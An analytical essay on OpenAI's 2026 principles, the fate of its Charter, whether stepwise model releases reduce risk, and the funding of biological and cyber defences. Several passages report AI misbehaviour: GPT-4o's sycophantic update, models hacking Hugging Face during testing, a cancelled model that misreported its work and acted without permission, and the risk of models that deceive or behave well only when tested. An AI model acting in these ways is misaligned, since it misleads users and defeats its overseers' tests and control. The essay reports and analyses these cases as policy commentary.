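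The count does show that OpenAI now organizes its promises differently. The Charter ties nearly every duty to AGI, including those on influence over its deployment, research to make it safe, and public goods on the path to it. In the 2026 principles, Altman writes mostly about AI in general, and his two examples of danger could arise well before anybody calls a model AGI. A safety duty that covers AI in general applies now, rather than possibly years from now. But the Charter's AGI clauses were the ones that dealt with the most powerful systems, and Altman replaced few of them.

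A word count can't show that OpenAI has lost interest in building AGI or become less careful. Altman also uses "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" in the 2026 text, which a search for "AGI" misses, and four months later he was predicting AGI within the year. TechRadar compares the principles with a post on Altman's blog from eleven months earlier, in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started", and finds that the language has softened. A change of tone has many possible causes. Desmarais found one in a blog post from earlier in April, where Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that no one holds the ring. On that account, Altman might avoid the word because of its effect on people while still building AGI as fast as before.

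The verb "commit" is perhaps more telling. OpenAI used "commit" or "committed" five times in the Charter, about the principles as a whole, its influence over AGI, safety research, the stop-and-assist pledge and public goods. Altman uses it once, in his closing lines, where OpenAI is "committed to doing our part to make the future better than the past", a commitment that nobody could ever show OpenAI had broken. He makes other promises, mostly with "we will", so this count needs the same caution.

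### Whether the Charter still applies

The record doesn't support treating the 2026 principles as a new edition of the Charter. Altman never mentions the Charter or says that his principles replace it. The Charter was on OpenAI's website in June, with the stop-and-assist clause intact, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. Several reports nevertheless treated the principles as a new edition. Desmarais described them as an update to an existing document and wrote that OpenAI would "no longer step aside" for a safer project, and caput calls the 2026 text the "new version". Digital Today accurately wrote that the language on stopping competition is absent from the new document.

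Altman kept the Charter's mission in the April principles, so heise is also wrong to say in its headline that OpenAI redefined it. The changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, are separate.

Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". The Charter was meant to last more than a few years, since its introduction says that it will guide OpenAI throughout the development of AGI.

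The 2025 agreements made the Charter part of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware. The California memorandum requires OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." Under Delaware's more direct condition, the business will use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain quotes an attorney in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got."

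Under these agreements, OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including changes to the business's mission or control, but the list doesn't include a change to the Charter. It does mention the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the company's certificate of incorporation. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a particular web address. This most naturally means the text there in October 2025, though OpenAI could argue that it is free to edit the page. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

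Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but pointed out that the stop-and-assist commitment isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the business legally. California would have a fairly simple complaint if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, but the complaint would be much harder to win if OpenAI left it up and kept competing with a careful rival a year from AGI. In the second case, the attorney general would have to prove that the commitment's loose conditions were met and that "will use" created a duty.

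The Charter may once have had more legal force. In a 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's old structure subordinated all commercial interests to the mission and the Charter, and that the attorneys general could enforce both. If that is correct, the Charter lost most of its legal force in October 2025, six months before Altman published the new principles. Press coverage in April largely missed this because the Charter's text hadn't changed.

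OpenAI has not made clear which document prevails. Its June policy agenda named Altman's five principles as its guide, but the Charter's page still describes the Charter as the principles OpenAI uses to pursue its mission. The company seems to treat the 2026 principles as current while keeping the Charter published. The two don't explicitly contradict each other, so OpenAI could follow both, and its agreement with Delaware means it can't simply ignore the Charter.

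In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regarded the stop-and-assist pledge. The group asked the company to use its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October, to confirm the pledge and explain how it would carry it out. The group had already asked for such an explanation in November 2025.

### Retreat or change of subject

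Critics, including caput in a post and TechRadar in its complaint about room for manoeuvre, see the new principles as a retreat. The evidence for this reading is mostly in the seven missing clauses. Several of them obliged OpenAI to do things that could cost it money: serve humanity first, limit conflicts of interest, and stop competing with a careful rival. OpenAI also describes competition differently now. In 2018 it described competition near AGI as a danger. In the November 2026 statement, it wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

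A more sympathetic reading is that OpenAI changed its focus because the problem had changed. heise takes roughly this view when it describes a shift from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's present effects on society. The stop-and-assist clause makes sense in a race between a few laboratories, where one withdrawal makes a difference. By 2026 several companies were competing at the frontier, and if OpenAI withdrew in favour of one, the others would still be racing. OpenAI's good conduct also cannot prevent the misuse of other companies' models. On this reading, a document about vaccines, software and governments is more useful than one about how a single laboratory should behave.

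The sympathetic reading explains what Altman added much better than what he left out. A company can promise both to help society defend itself and to put humanity first without making either promise harder to keep. The growing number of competitors is a good reason to rewrite the stop-and-assist clause, perhaps as an offer to stop if two or three others do the same. It doesn't explain why Altman dropped the language about sharing safety research, since sharing becomes more valuable as more companies build powerful models. He gives no reason for any of these omissions.

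The stop-and-assist clause was always loose enough for OpenAI to deny that its conditions held, so it was less binding than the charge of retreat implies. The largest loss of legal force probably came with the restructuring, which also preserved a stronger check than either statement of principles contains. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial in May that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He didn't say publicly which models or why. The committee's power doesn't depend on how Altman words his principles, but it applies to OpenAI's own releases and creates no duty to help a rival that reaches AGI first.

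## Whether releasing models in steps reduces risk

Altman calls iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out", and much of the resilience principle depends on it. In this process, which can fail at any step, OpenAI tests a model, releases it to some or all users, watches how they use it, corrects problems, and gives society time to adjust before releasing the next model.

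| Step | What can go wrong | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The tests miss a dangerous behaviour | Users find a problem that no test measured |
| Release | Too many people get the model before OpenAI knows its faults | Problems multiply as access widens |
| Observe | Harm happens out of OpenAI's sight, or its measures mistake harm for success | Police, journalists or outside researchers find out first |
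| Correct | The fix fails or comes too late | The problem returns, or the damage remains after the fix |
| Wait | Defences take longer to build than the wait allows | Attackers exploit weaknesses that everyone knew about |
| Release the next model | The new model differs so much that old lessons don't apply | Safeguards that worked on the old model fail on the new one |

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the stepwise release of GPT-3, a language model that the company opened to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI analysed the risks in advance, started with a private trial, ran small pilots of unfamiliar uses, reviewed what customers were building and limited how much they could use the model. It dropped the waiting list only when it had more confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

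The results are some of the best evidence for releasing models in steps, because it is hard to see how OpenAI could have learned the same things in a laboratory. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles written by people. In a pilot, the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

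This is still a company's account of its own work, and it covers only the misuse that OpenAI noticed. The harms were also fairly mild, so OpenAI could discover them after release without serious consequences.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2. GPT-2 was weak by later standards and tended to drift into nonsense after a few paragraphs, but it wrote far better than its predecessor. OpenAI feared malicious use, so it released four versions, from smallest to largest. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

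*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2's release, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave four research organizations access to the full model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, so the staged process informed the decision as intended.

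Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI saw people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Detection went less well. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI's detector recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

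A hypothetical example shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 machine-written articles, but it would also flag 49,500 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be right. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten flags in eleven would be right.

OpenAI released the full model anyway, along with the detector, although it knew the detector could help people evade detection. The nine-month staged release gave researchers time to study the risks but didn't produce a reliable defence. The lack of one turned out not to matter much, because the threat was small.

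Other developers also limited what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large as the full model. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, and two other groups had adopted staged releases. By November other developers had released larger models, so OpenAI continued its staged release mostly to give the field a test case. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

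### Whether the worry was misplaced

OpenAI gave a similar account in its 2025 post on safety, before Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced. It attributed its caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected the company's 2025 account of GPT-2's release. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage was closely involved in the discussions about releasing the model. He wrote that OpenAI had released it incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this was fully consistent with iterative deployment. He said that none of the caution depended on AGI arriving suddenly. He was more concerned about the burden of proof, because he thought the 2025 post treated safety concerns as alarmist and implied that OpenAI should keep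 releasing models unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

OpenAI's documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main facts. They describe a release in steps, with research between them, and the dangers they discuss are propaganda, spam and phishing. Clark's remark gives OpenAI's version some support, since it shows that OpenAI was partly practising for AGI. But a company could want practice whether it expected AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually.

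OpenAI may have softened the 2025 passage soon after publishing it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a version in which OpenAI called its caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The current text uses "outsized" instead and says that safety lessons come from such caution.

Altman's 2026 version is closer to Brundage's account because it leaves out the sudden leap and says the worry led OpenAI to iterative deployment. Altman also seems right about the outcome, at least on the evidence OpenAI had by November 2019. But a worry can be reasonable at the time and still turn out to be wrong. The precaution delayed the largest version of one model by nine months and led to the strategy Altman now values highly. The more useful lesson for the next uncertain model is that a delay can do little harm. That lesson would also fit Altman's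 promise, under empowerment, to lean towards caution when OpenAI is uncertain.

### The conditions the method needs

Releasing models in steps reduces risk only if the harm appears after release, somebody can see it, OpenAI can reverse it, and OpenAI corrects it before the next step. Spammers' use of GPT-3 met all four conditions reasonably well, but other harms would not.

Releasing a model carefully would not catch harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing. Some harm after release is also hard to detect. OpenAI can monitor conversations on its own servers, but it would have little to notice if a person asked a few innocent-looking questions about biology and then worked in a private laboratory.

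OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its servers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the file of learned parameters) once people have downloaded them. It released GPT-2 as weights, so each stage was permanent, and starting with the small versions was one of the few ways to limit the harm from a mistake. OpenAI's later models mostly run on its own servers, which makes releasing in steps safer now than it was with GPT-2, the case that inspired the method. Users still keep what they learned from a model after OpenAI withdraws it.

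Each model also has to resemble the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 post, which describes insights from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

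### GPT-4o: a mistake corrected after release

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

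OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the causes. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

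Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal tests generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

That small trial was itself a release in steps, and OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from it. If a model is too agreeable, asking users whether they are pleased won't reveal the fault. A larger trial of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident. This is a serious problem for releasing models in steps, because a company can watch its users closely and still misread what it sees.

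OpenAI fixed the problem quickly once it had recognized it, starting the rollback only four days after the rollout began. But the conditions were favourable, because the behaviour was glaring, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the old version still existed. A milder form of flattery could have lasted much longer. Restoring the old model also did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

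In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which addresses one likely cause. It later promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

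OpenAI seems to have acted on that promise in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

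This time OpenAI caught the problem in testing, before it reached users. Together, the two cases are decent evidence that the company can learn from a mistake, though outsiders can't tell how much the 2025 promise influenced the 2026 decision. The cancellation is weaker evidence that releasing models is useful, since OpenAI found these faults without a release.

### Failures that allow no second try

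OpenAI learned from the sycophancy episode because it survived the mistake and could study it. The most important objection to iterative deployment is that some mistakes wouldn't allow this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, has long argued that developers must align the first dangerously capable system correctly on the first real try, because a failure could kill everyone. The objection also applies to lesser disasters. If a model helped someone create a contagious pathogen, the disease would keep spreading after OpenAI withdrew the model.

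A good record with weaker models may also be poor evidence about stronger ones. Suppose a model would deceive its developers only if it were capable enough to get away with it. Ten safe releases of less capable models would then give OpenAI very little evidence about how a more capable eleventh model would behave.

In Nolan's report, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, made the related criticism that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That seems too strong for GPT-3's early release, which began with a small group and close monitoring. It better describes the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI gave to everyone within two days despite its testers' doubts.

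OpenAI accepts the premise of the objection, writing in its 2025 post that AI's failures could extend to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even relative to their benefits. In such cases it would probably test the models in secure, controlled settings. It might then limit access to trusted users, deploy the model in a restricted environment, or release something the AI had developed while keeping the AI private. It also plans to layer its safeguards so that an accident would require all of them to fail. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) adds that nobody should release a superintelligent system unless they can reliably align and control it.

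This is a good answer for some kinds of misuse. If a model designed a vaccine, for example, OpenAI could share the vaccine without giving the public a tool that could also design pathogens. But the answer is an exception to iterative deployment. OpenAI would rely on private tests and restricted access for the most dangerous models, so most people couldn't get used to those models by using them.

OpenAI would also have to recognize such a model before releasing it. Its tests missed sycophancy in 2025, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI tests much more heavily for the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But a model that behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested could pass even thorough tests.

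Despite this objection, iterative deployment can still help find and fix recoverable problems, which include most of those OpenAI has reported from its released models. But the objection means that OpenAI can't use its success with those problems to justify releasing a model that might cause an irrecoverable one.

### The adaptation window

Society needs time to prepare even for harms it can recover from. The adaptation window is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Let W be the length of this window and D the time it takes to build and install a defence, counted from the capability's first appearance. If D is longer than W, society is exposed for D − W.

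Suppose a capability becomes widely available after 6 months and the defence takes 15. Society is then exposed for 9 months. If every developer held the capability back for another three months while work on defences continued, the exposure would fall to 6 months. But if one rival released an equally capable model after four months, the exposure would rise to 11 months however careful OpenAI had been, because it begins with the earliest release.

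OpenAI's actual releases were much less than 15 months apart. The table shows its main frontier releases from April to November 2026. The GPT-5.5 date comes from *OpenAI May 2026*, published by the software company blog Codersera, and the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra dates come from OpenAI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | General release or launch | Days since the previous one |
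|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

OpenAI's frontier model releases are 69 days apart on average. That is ample time to fix a problem like the GPT-4o update, which took OpenAI less than a week. But at that pace, OpenAI would release six more frontier models during the 15 months that the defence takes in the illustration. Smaller steps, as Trager recommends, make it easier to apply the lessons of one model to the next, but they don't give society more time unless overall progress also slows.

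OpenAI also widens access in steps, but quickly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, 13 days before the general release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first and planned to offer it to paying users within days. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's launch, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as intelligent as Astra at one-fifth of the price.

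A wide release by OpenAI doesn't necessarily end the adaptation window, because its safeguards may still keep most users from using a dangerous capability. The window closes when enough people can use that capability without effective safeguards, perhaps by bypassing OpenAI's or downloading another developer's model.

Falling costs make this more likely over time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a dangerous task that cost $1 million in computing when it first became possible would cost about $40,000 after 15 months, when the defence in the illustration was ready. OpenAI's faster estimate from November 2025, 40-fold a year for a given level of intelligence, would bring the cost down to about $10,000.

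These figures are only a rough guide to danger, because an attacker may need materials, skill and a way around a model's safeguards, as well as a model that scores well on benchmarks. Falling costs help defenders too, but they also mean that more people may soon be able to afford a capability that only a few wealthy organizations can afford now.

OpenAI uses a similar idea for software. In September, it described a "defender's window", a limited period in which organizations can use AI to find and fix their weaknesses first. A week earlier, its open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". If that is right, defences that take years to install will come too late for the first wave of attacks.

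Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees the need for defence as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also warned that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better models could shorten D, the time to build the defence, but training them faster could also shorten W, the window. Suppose faster progress cut D from 15 months to 10 and W from 6 months to 3. The exposure would fall from 9 months to 7. If the defence took 13 months instead of 10, the exposure would rise to 10 months. Pachocki's argument for speed therefore depends on how quickly people can turn better models into defences that hospitals, utilities and governments use.

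## Whether society's defences are being built

In its recommendations of 6 November 2025, five months before Altman made resilience a principle, OpenAI called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. As the internet spread, people protected it by building a field of encryption protocols, technical standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, rather than relying on a single law or company. OpenAI wrote that this reduced the risk to "a level society could live with" without eliminating it, and that national governments could use industrial policy to encourage something similar for AI.

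OpenAI also recommended in the document that frontier developers agree on shared safety standards, that public oversight match the models' capabilities, and that developers and governments keep measuring AI's effects. It argued that adults should be free to use AI on their own terms, within broad limits set by society.

OpenAI described two views of how AI will develop. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, and society will have a chance to adapt to it with ordinary policy tools. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it, and typical regulation can't do much. OpenAI considers a resilience ecosystem essential in both cases, but its argument is more convincing for the slower one. Standards bodies and response teams grow at roughly the speed of other institutions, so a technology that moved too fast for regulators would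 probably move too fast for them too. For the faster case, OpenAI added that it would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

### Cybersecurity, fire and electricity as models

Cybersecurity is a reasonable model in some ways, because many independent groups built it and accepted that some attacks would succeed. But after decades of work it still has large gaps. When OpenAI announced its Daybreak programme for essential services in September 2026, it described defenders with limited staff and budgets who look after "complex and aging systems". Software is also easier to fix than most of society, because a company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines overnight, which nobody can do for something like a hospital's ventilation.

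Wojciech Zaremba's June 2026 essay for the OpenAI Foundation uses fire and electricity as its main parallels. Fire gave people warmth and cooked food, but it also burned down their cities. Societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes, and Zaremba writes that this resilience "took millennia". Resilience to electricity took decades. The first National Electrical Code in the United States appeared in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's Pearl Street Station opened. At its 2026 pace of one frontier model every 69 days, OpenAI would release about 80 in fifteen years.

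Besides the difference in speed, human attackers look for ways around defences and get better tools with each new model, whereas fire behaves as it always has, so a wall that resisted it in 1900 still does. Zaremba's examples do support the more modest claim that many partial defences can together make a dangerous technology tolerable.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues make the idea more precise by defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. This distinguishes adaptation from attempts to control what developers build or who can use it. Adaptive measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. With an engineered pathogen, for example, DNA suppliers can help avoid an attack by screening orders, respirators can protect people during one, and medical treatment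 can remedy some of the harm.

Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation partly because capabilities become harder to control as more developers reach the frontier, which is close to Altman's reasoning. But they recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on capabilities.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience at the centre of AI policy and oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would make society more fragile. They also argue that many defences have to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider has more and can filter out the fraud.

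Their optimism depends on AI spreading slowly because people and organizations take time to change how they work. That may be true of most of the economy but not of attackers. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a water utility may have to wait for next year's budget to improve its defences.

### The Foundation's money, from pledge to payment

Altman promised the OpenAI Foundation's resources for resilience, but most of the published figures also cover other work.

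| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged in 2025, with no end date | $25 billion | Resilience and disease research together |
| Expected over the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All programmes |
| Being finalized in June 2026 | More than $130 million | Resilience |
| Approved in the eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes |
| Paid by early December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | All programmes |
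| Announced by one resilience grantee | $17.2 million | Early detection of pathogens |

If approvals count as investment, the Foundation reached its $1 billion target more than three months early. But it has paid out only several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion pledge, even if it spent all of that money on resilience and disease.

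The known grants and programmes left about $600 million of the approved $1 billion unexplained. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) reports another $250 million for research on "economic futures". If the board has approved that money in full, about $350 million remains unexplained, and resilience could have received between about $130 million and about $480 million, depending on how much of the remainder went to it. The total also depends on whether work on AI's economic effects counts as resilience. Zaremba considers those effects part of the broader resilience agenda, but the Foundation runs that work as a separate programme.

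The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about other grants. It published the names of all 163 community nonprofits in its 2026 fund, and Mahajan and Trefethen named several recipients of its grants for scientific data. The possible need to keep some security work private seems a weak reason to withhold a whole list of resilience grants.

The best-documented resilience grant is the $17.2 million that SecureBio announced it had received from the Foundation for its detection work. SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for dangerous pathogens and tests AI models for biological risk. If the grant is part of the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of that total.

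OpenAI the company makes separate grants. In August it awarded grants to 14 organizations, including one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

### Defences against an unknown germ

Health services usually prepare for particular diseases, with a test for influenza or a vaccine against measles. An engineered pathogen might not be one they have prepared for. Pathogen-agnostic countermeasures avoid this problem by acting on something many germs share, such as the air they travel through or the genetic material they carry.

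Protective equipment is the simplest example. A respirator filters particles from the air its wearer breathes, whatever germ they carry. An N95 catches at least 95% of particles in a standard test, although it protects less if it fits badly and does nothing against a disease that spreads through food. A nearby stockpile can reach nurses and power-plant workers within days. If a government orders only after an outbreak begins, factories may need months to meet demand, as they did in 2020.

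Air cleaning protects everyone in a room, including people without masks. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters trap particles and ultraviolet light inactivates germs. Engineers express the combined effect as air changes per hour. If an infected person releases germs at a steady rate E into a well-mixed room of volume V with *a* air changes per hour, their concentration settles at about E ÷ (V × *a*). Going from two air changes per hour to eight therefore cuts the germs in the air to a quarter.

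Someone can put a portable filter in one classroom in an afternoon, but equipping a country's schools, hospitals and stations would probably take years. Once installed, though, the equipment works from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone knows there is one.

Early detection relies mainly on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so no one has to choose in advance what to look for. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP*, a call for research proposals, lists efforts to use it on wastewater, air, clinical samples, nasal swabs and the blood supply. Software then searches the results for signs of a threat, such as a sequence that appears engineered.

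SecureBio currently takes fourteen days to turn a sample into a result that people can act on. It plans to use the Foundation's grant to cut this to three days within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computing. It will also collect nasal swabs in three more cities and hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

If infections double every four days, an outbreak grows almost sevenfold during an eleven-day delay. The same delay would hardly matter for a slow virus that causes no symptoms for years, but without sequencing, such a virus might spread widely before anybody noticed it.

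Money seems to limit this work. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week, but it has run well below that because the materials are expensive. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would take "significantly more money and effort". IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government spend up to $100 million a year for two to three years on a national sequencing system.

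The Foundation's grant to SecureBio would cover between 6% and 9% of that cost. The Foundation could pay the full $300 million with less than 0.2% of the assets it held at the end of 2025, though most of those are shares it can't yet easily sell. At the current pace, OpenAI would release between 11 and 16 more frontier models in the two to three years it would take to complete the system.

Medical countermeasures are only partly pathogen-agnostic. A broad antiviral drug might work against a family of viruses, including new ones. A vaccine usually targets a particular germ, but developers can build the method of making it in advance and then adapt it. Western countries first authorized COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days.

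Even that would be slow for a fast outbreak. If infections doubled every four days unchecked, one case would become about 33 million in 100 days. Respirators and clean air would have to slow the spread while scientists worked on a vaccine, and detection would let both efforts start sooner. The cheaper physical defences are therefore a poor choice for spending cuts, though they involve less AI than the others.

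### What Rosalind Biodefense offers

OpenAI's own contribution to biodefence is mostly access to a model. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, in April 2026 and launched Rosalind Biodefense in May. Vetted developers of defensive tools can apply to use the model for free. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, nonprofits, small and medium-sized companies and groups affiliated with governments. Applicants must explain why AI would help, what success would look like and how they will share their results. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can request access separately for approved public health or biodefence work.

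OpenAI named several early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens orders for synthetic DNA by what a sequence would do, which could catch a dangerous design that isn't on any list.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model can help scientists find better candidates for medical countermeasures.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to speed up the screening of altered enzymes for treatments.
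- CEPI received access for its work on faster vaccines.

These are sensible partners, and DNA screening is particularly useful because it can stop an attack before anyone gets sick. But the experiments they described in May were planned or had just begun. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI gave the right groups access to its model, but little evidence yet of how much the model helps.

A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a broader plan covering access for defenders, medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measurement of results. OpenAI acknowledges that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, factories and clinics. It suggests that governments fund testing facilities and support manufacturing. It wants people to judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warning and faster scientific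 response, but gives no sums, deadlines or numerical targets for them.

Physical work limits how much a better model can speed up new defences. Suppose a defence takes 15 months, with three for design and twelve for testing, manufacturing and installation. A model that made the design work ten times faster would only reduce the total to about 12.3 months. Saving more time would require speeding up the later stages, where regulators, factories and builders do much of the work.

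### Daybreak and the shortage of repairs

OpenAI's largest programme for defenders is Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which launched on 3 September with $1 billion in funding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants organizations to use it within six months of the launch. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and the people who maintain open-source software.

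Organizations can get two levels of access. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved users specialized models for more sensitive tasks. A week after the launch, OpenAI offered every verified government body Blue at half the commercial price and Red at full price. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applicants aren't guaranteed funding, access or a timeline.

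After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI reports that their teams found problems, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. That is encouraging because operators often fear that a repair will interrupt service. But OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities or flaws were involved.

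The programme's other figures mostly measure its reach. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Utilities that serve more than half the US population attended a meeting that week. In November OpenAI introduced a Grid Protectors Program, according to its *Global Affairs* news page. OpenAI's launch announcement for Daybreak for Frontline Defenders gives no count of the flaws users have found or fixed.

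That count matters because finding flaws faster helps only if repairs keep up. Suppose a water utility used to find ten flaws a month and repair all ten. With AI, it finds 60 a month and repairs 20. It now repairs twice as many, but after six months 240 known flaws are still open.

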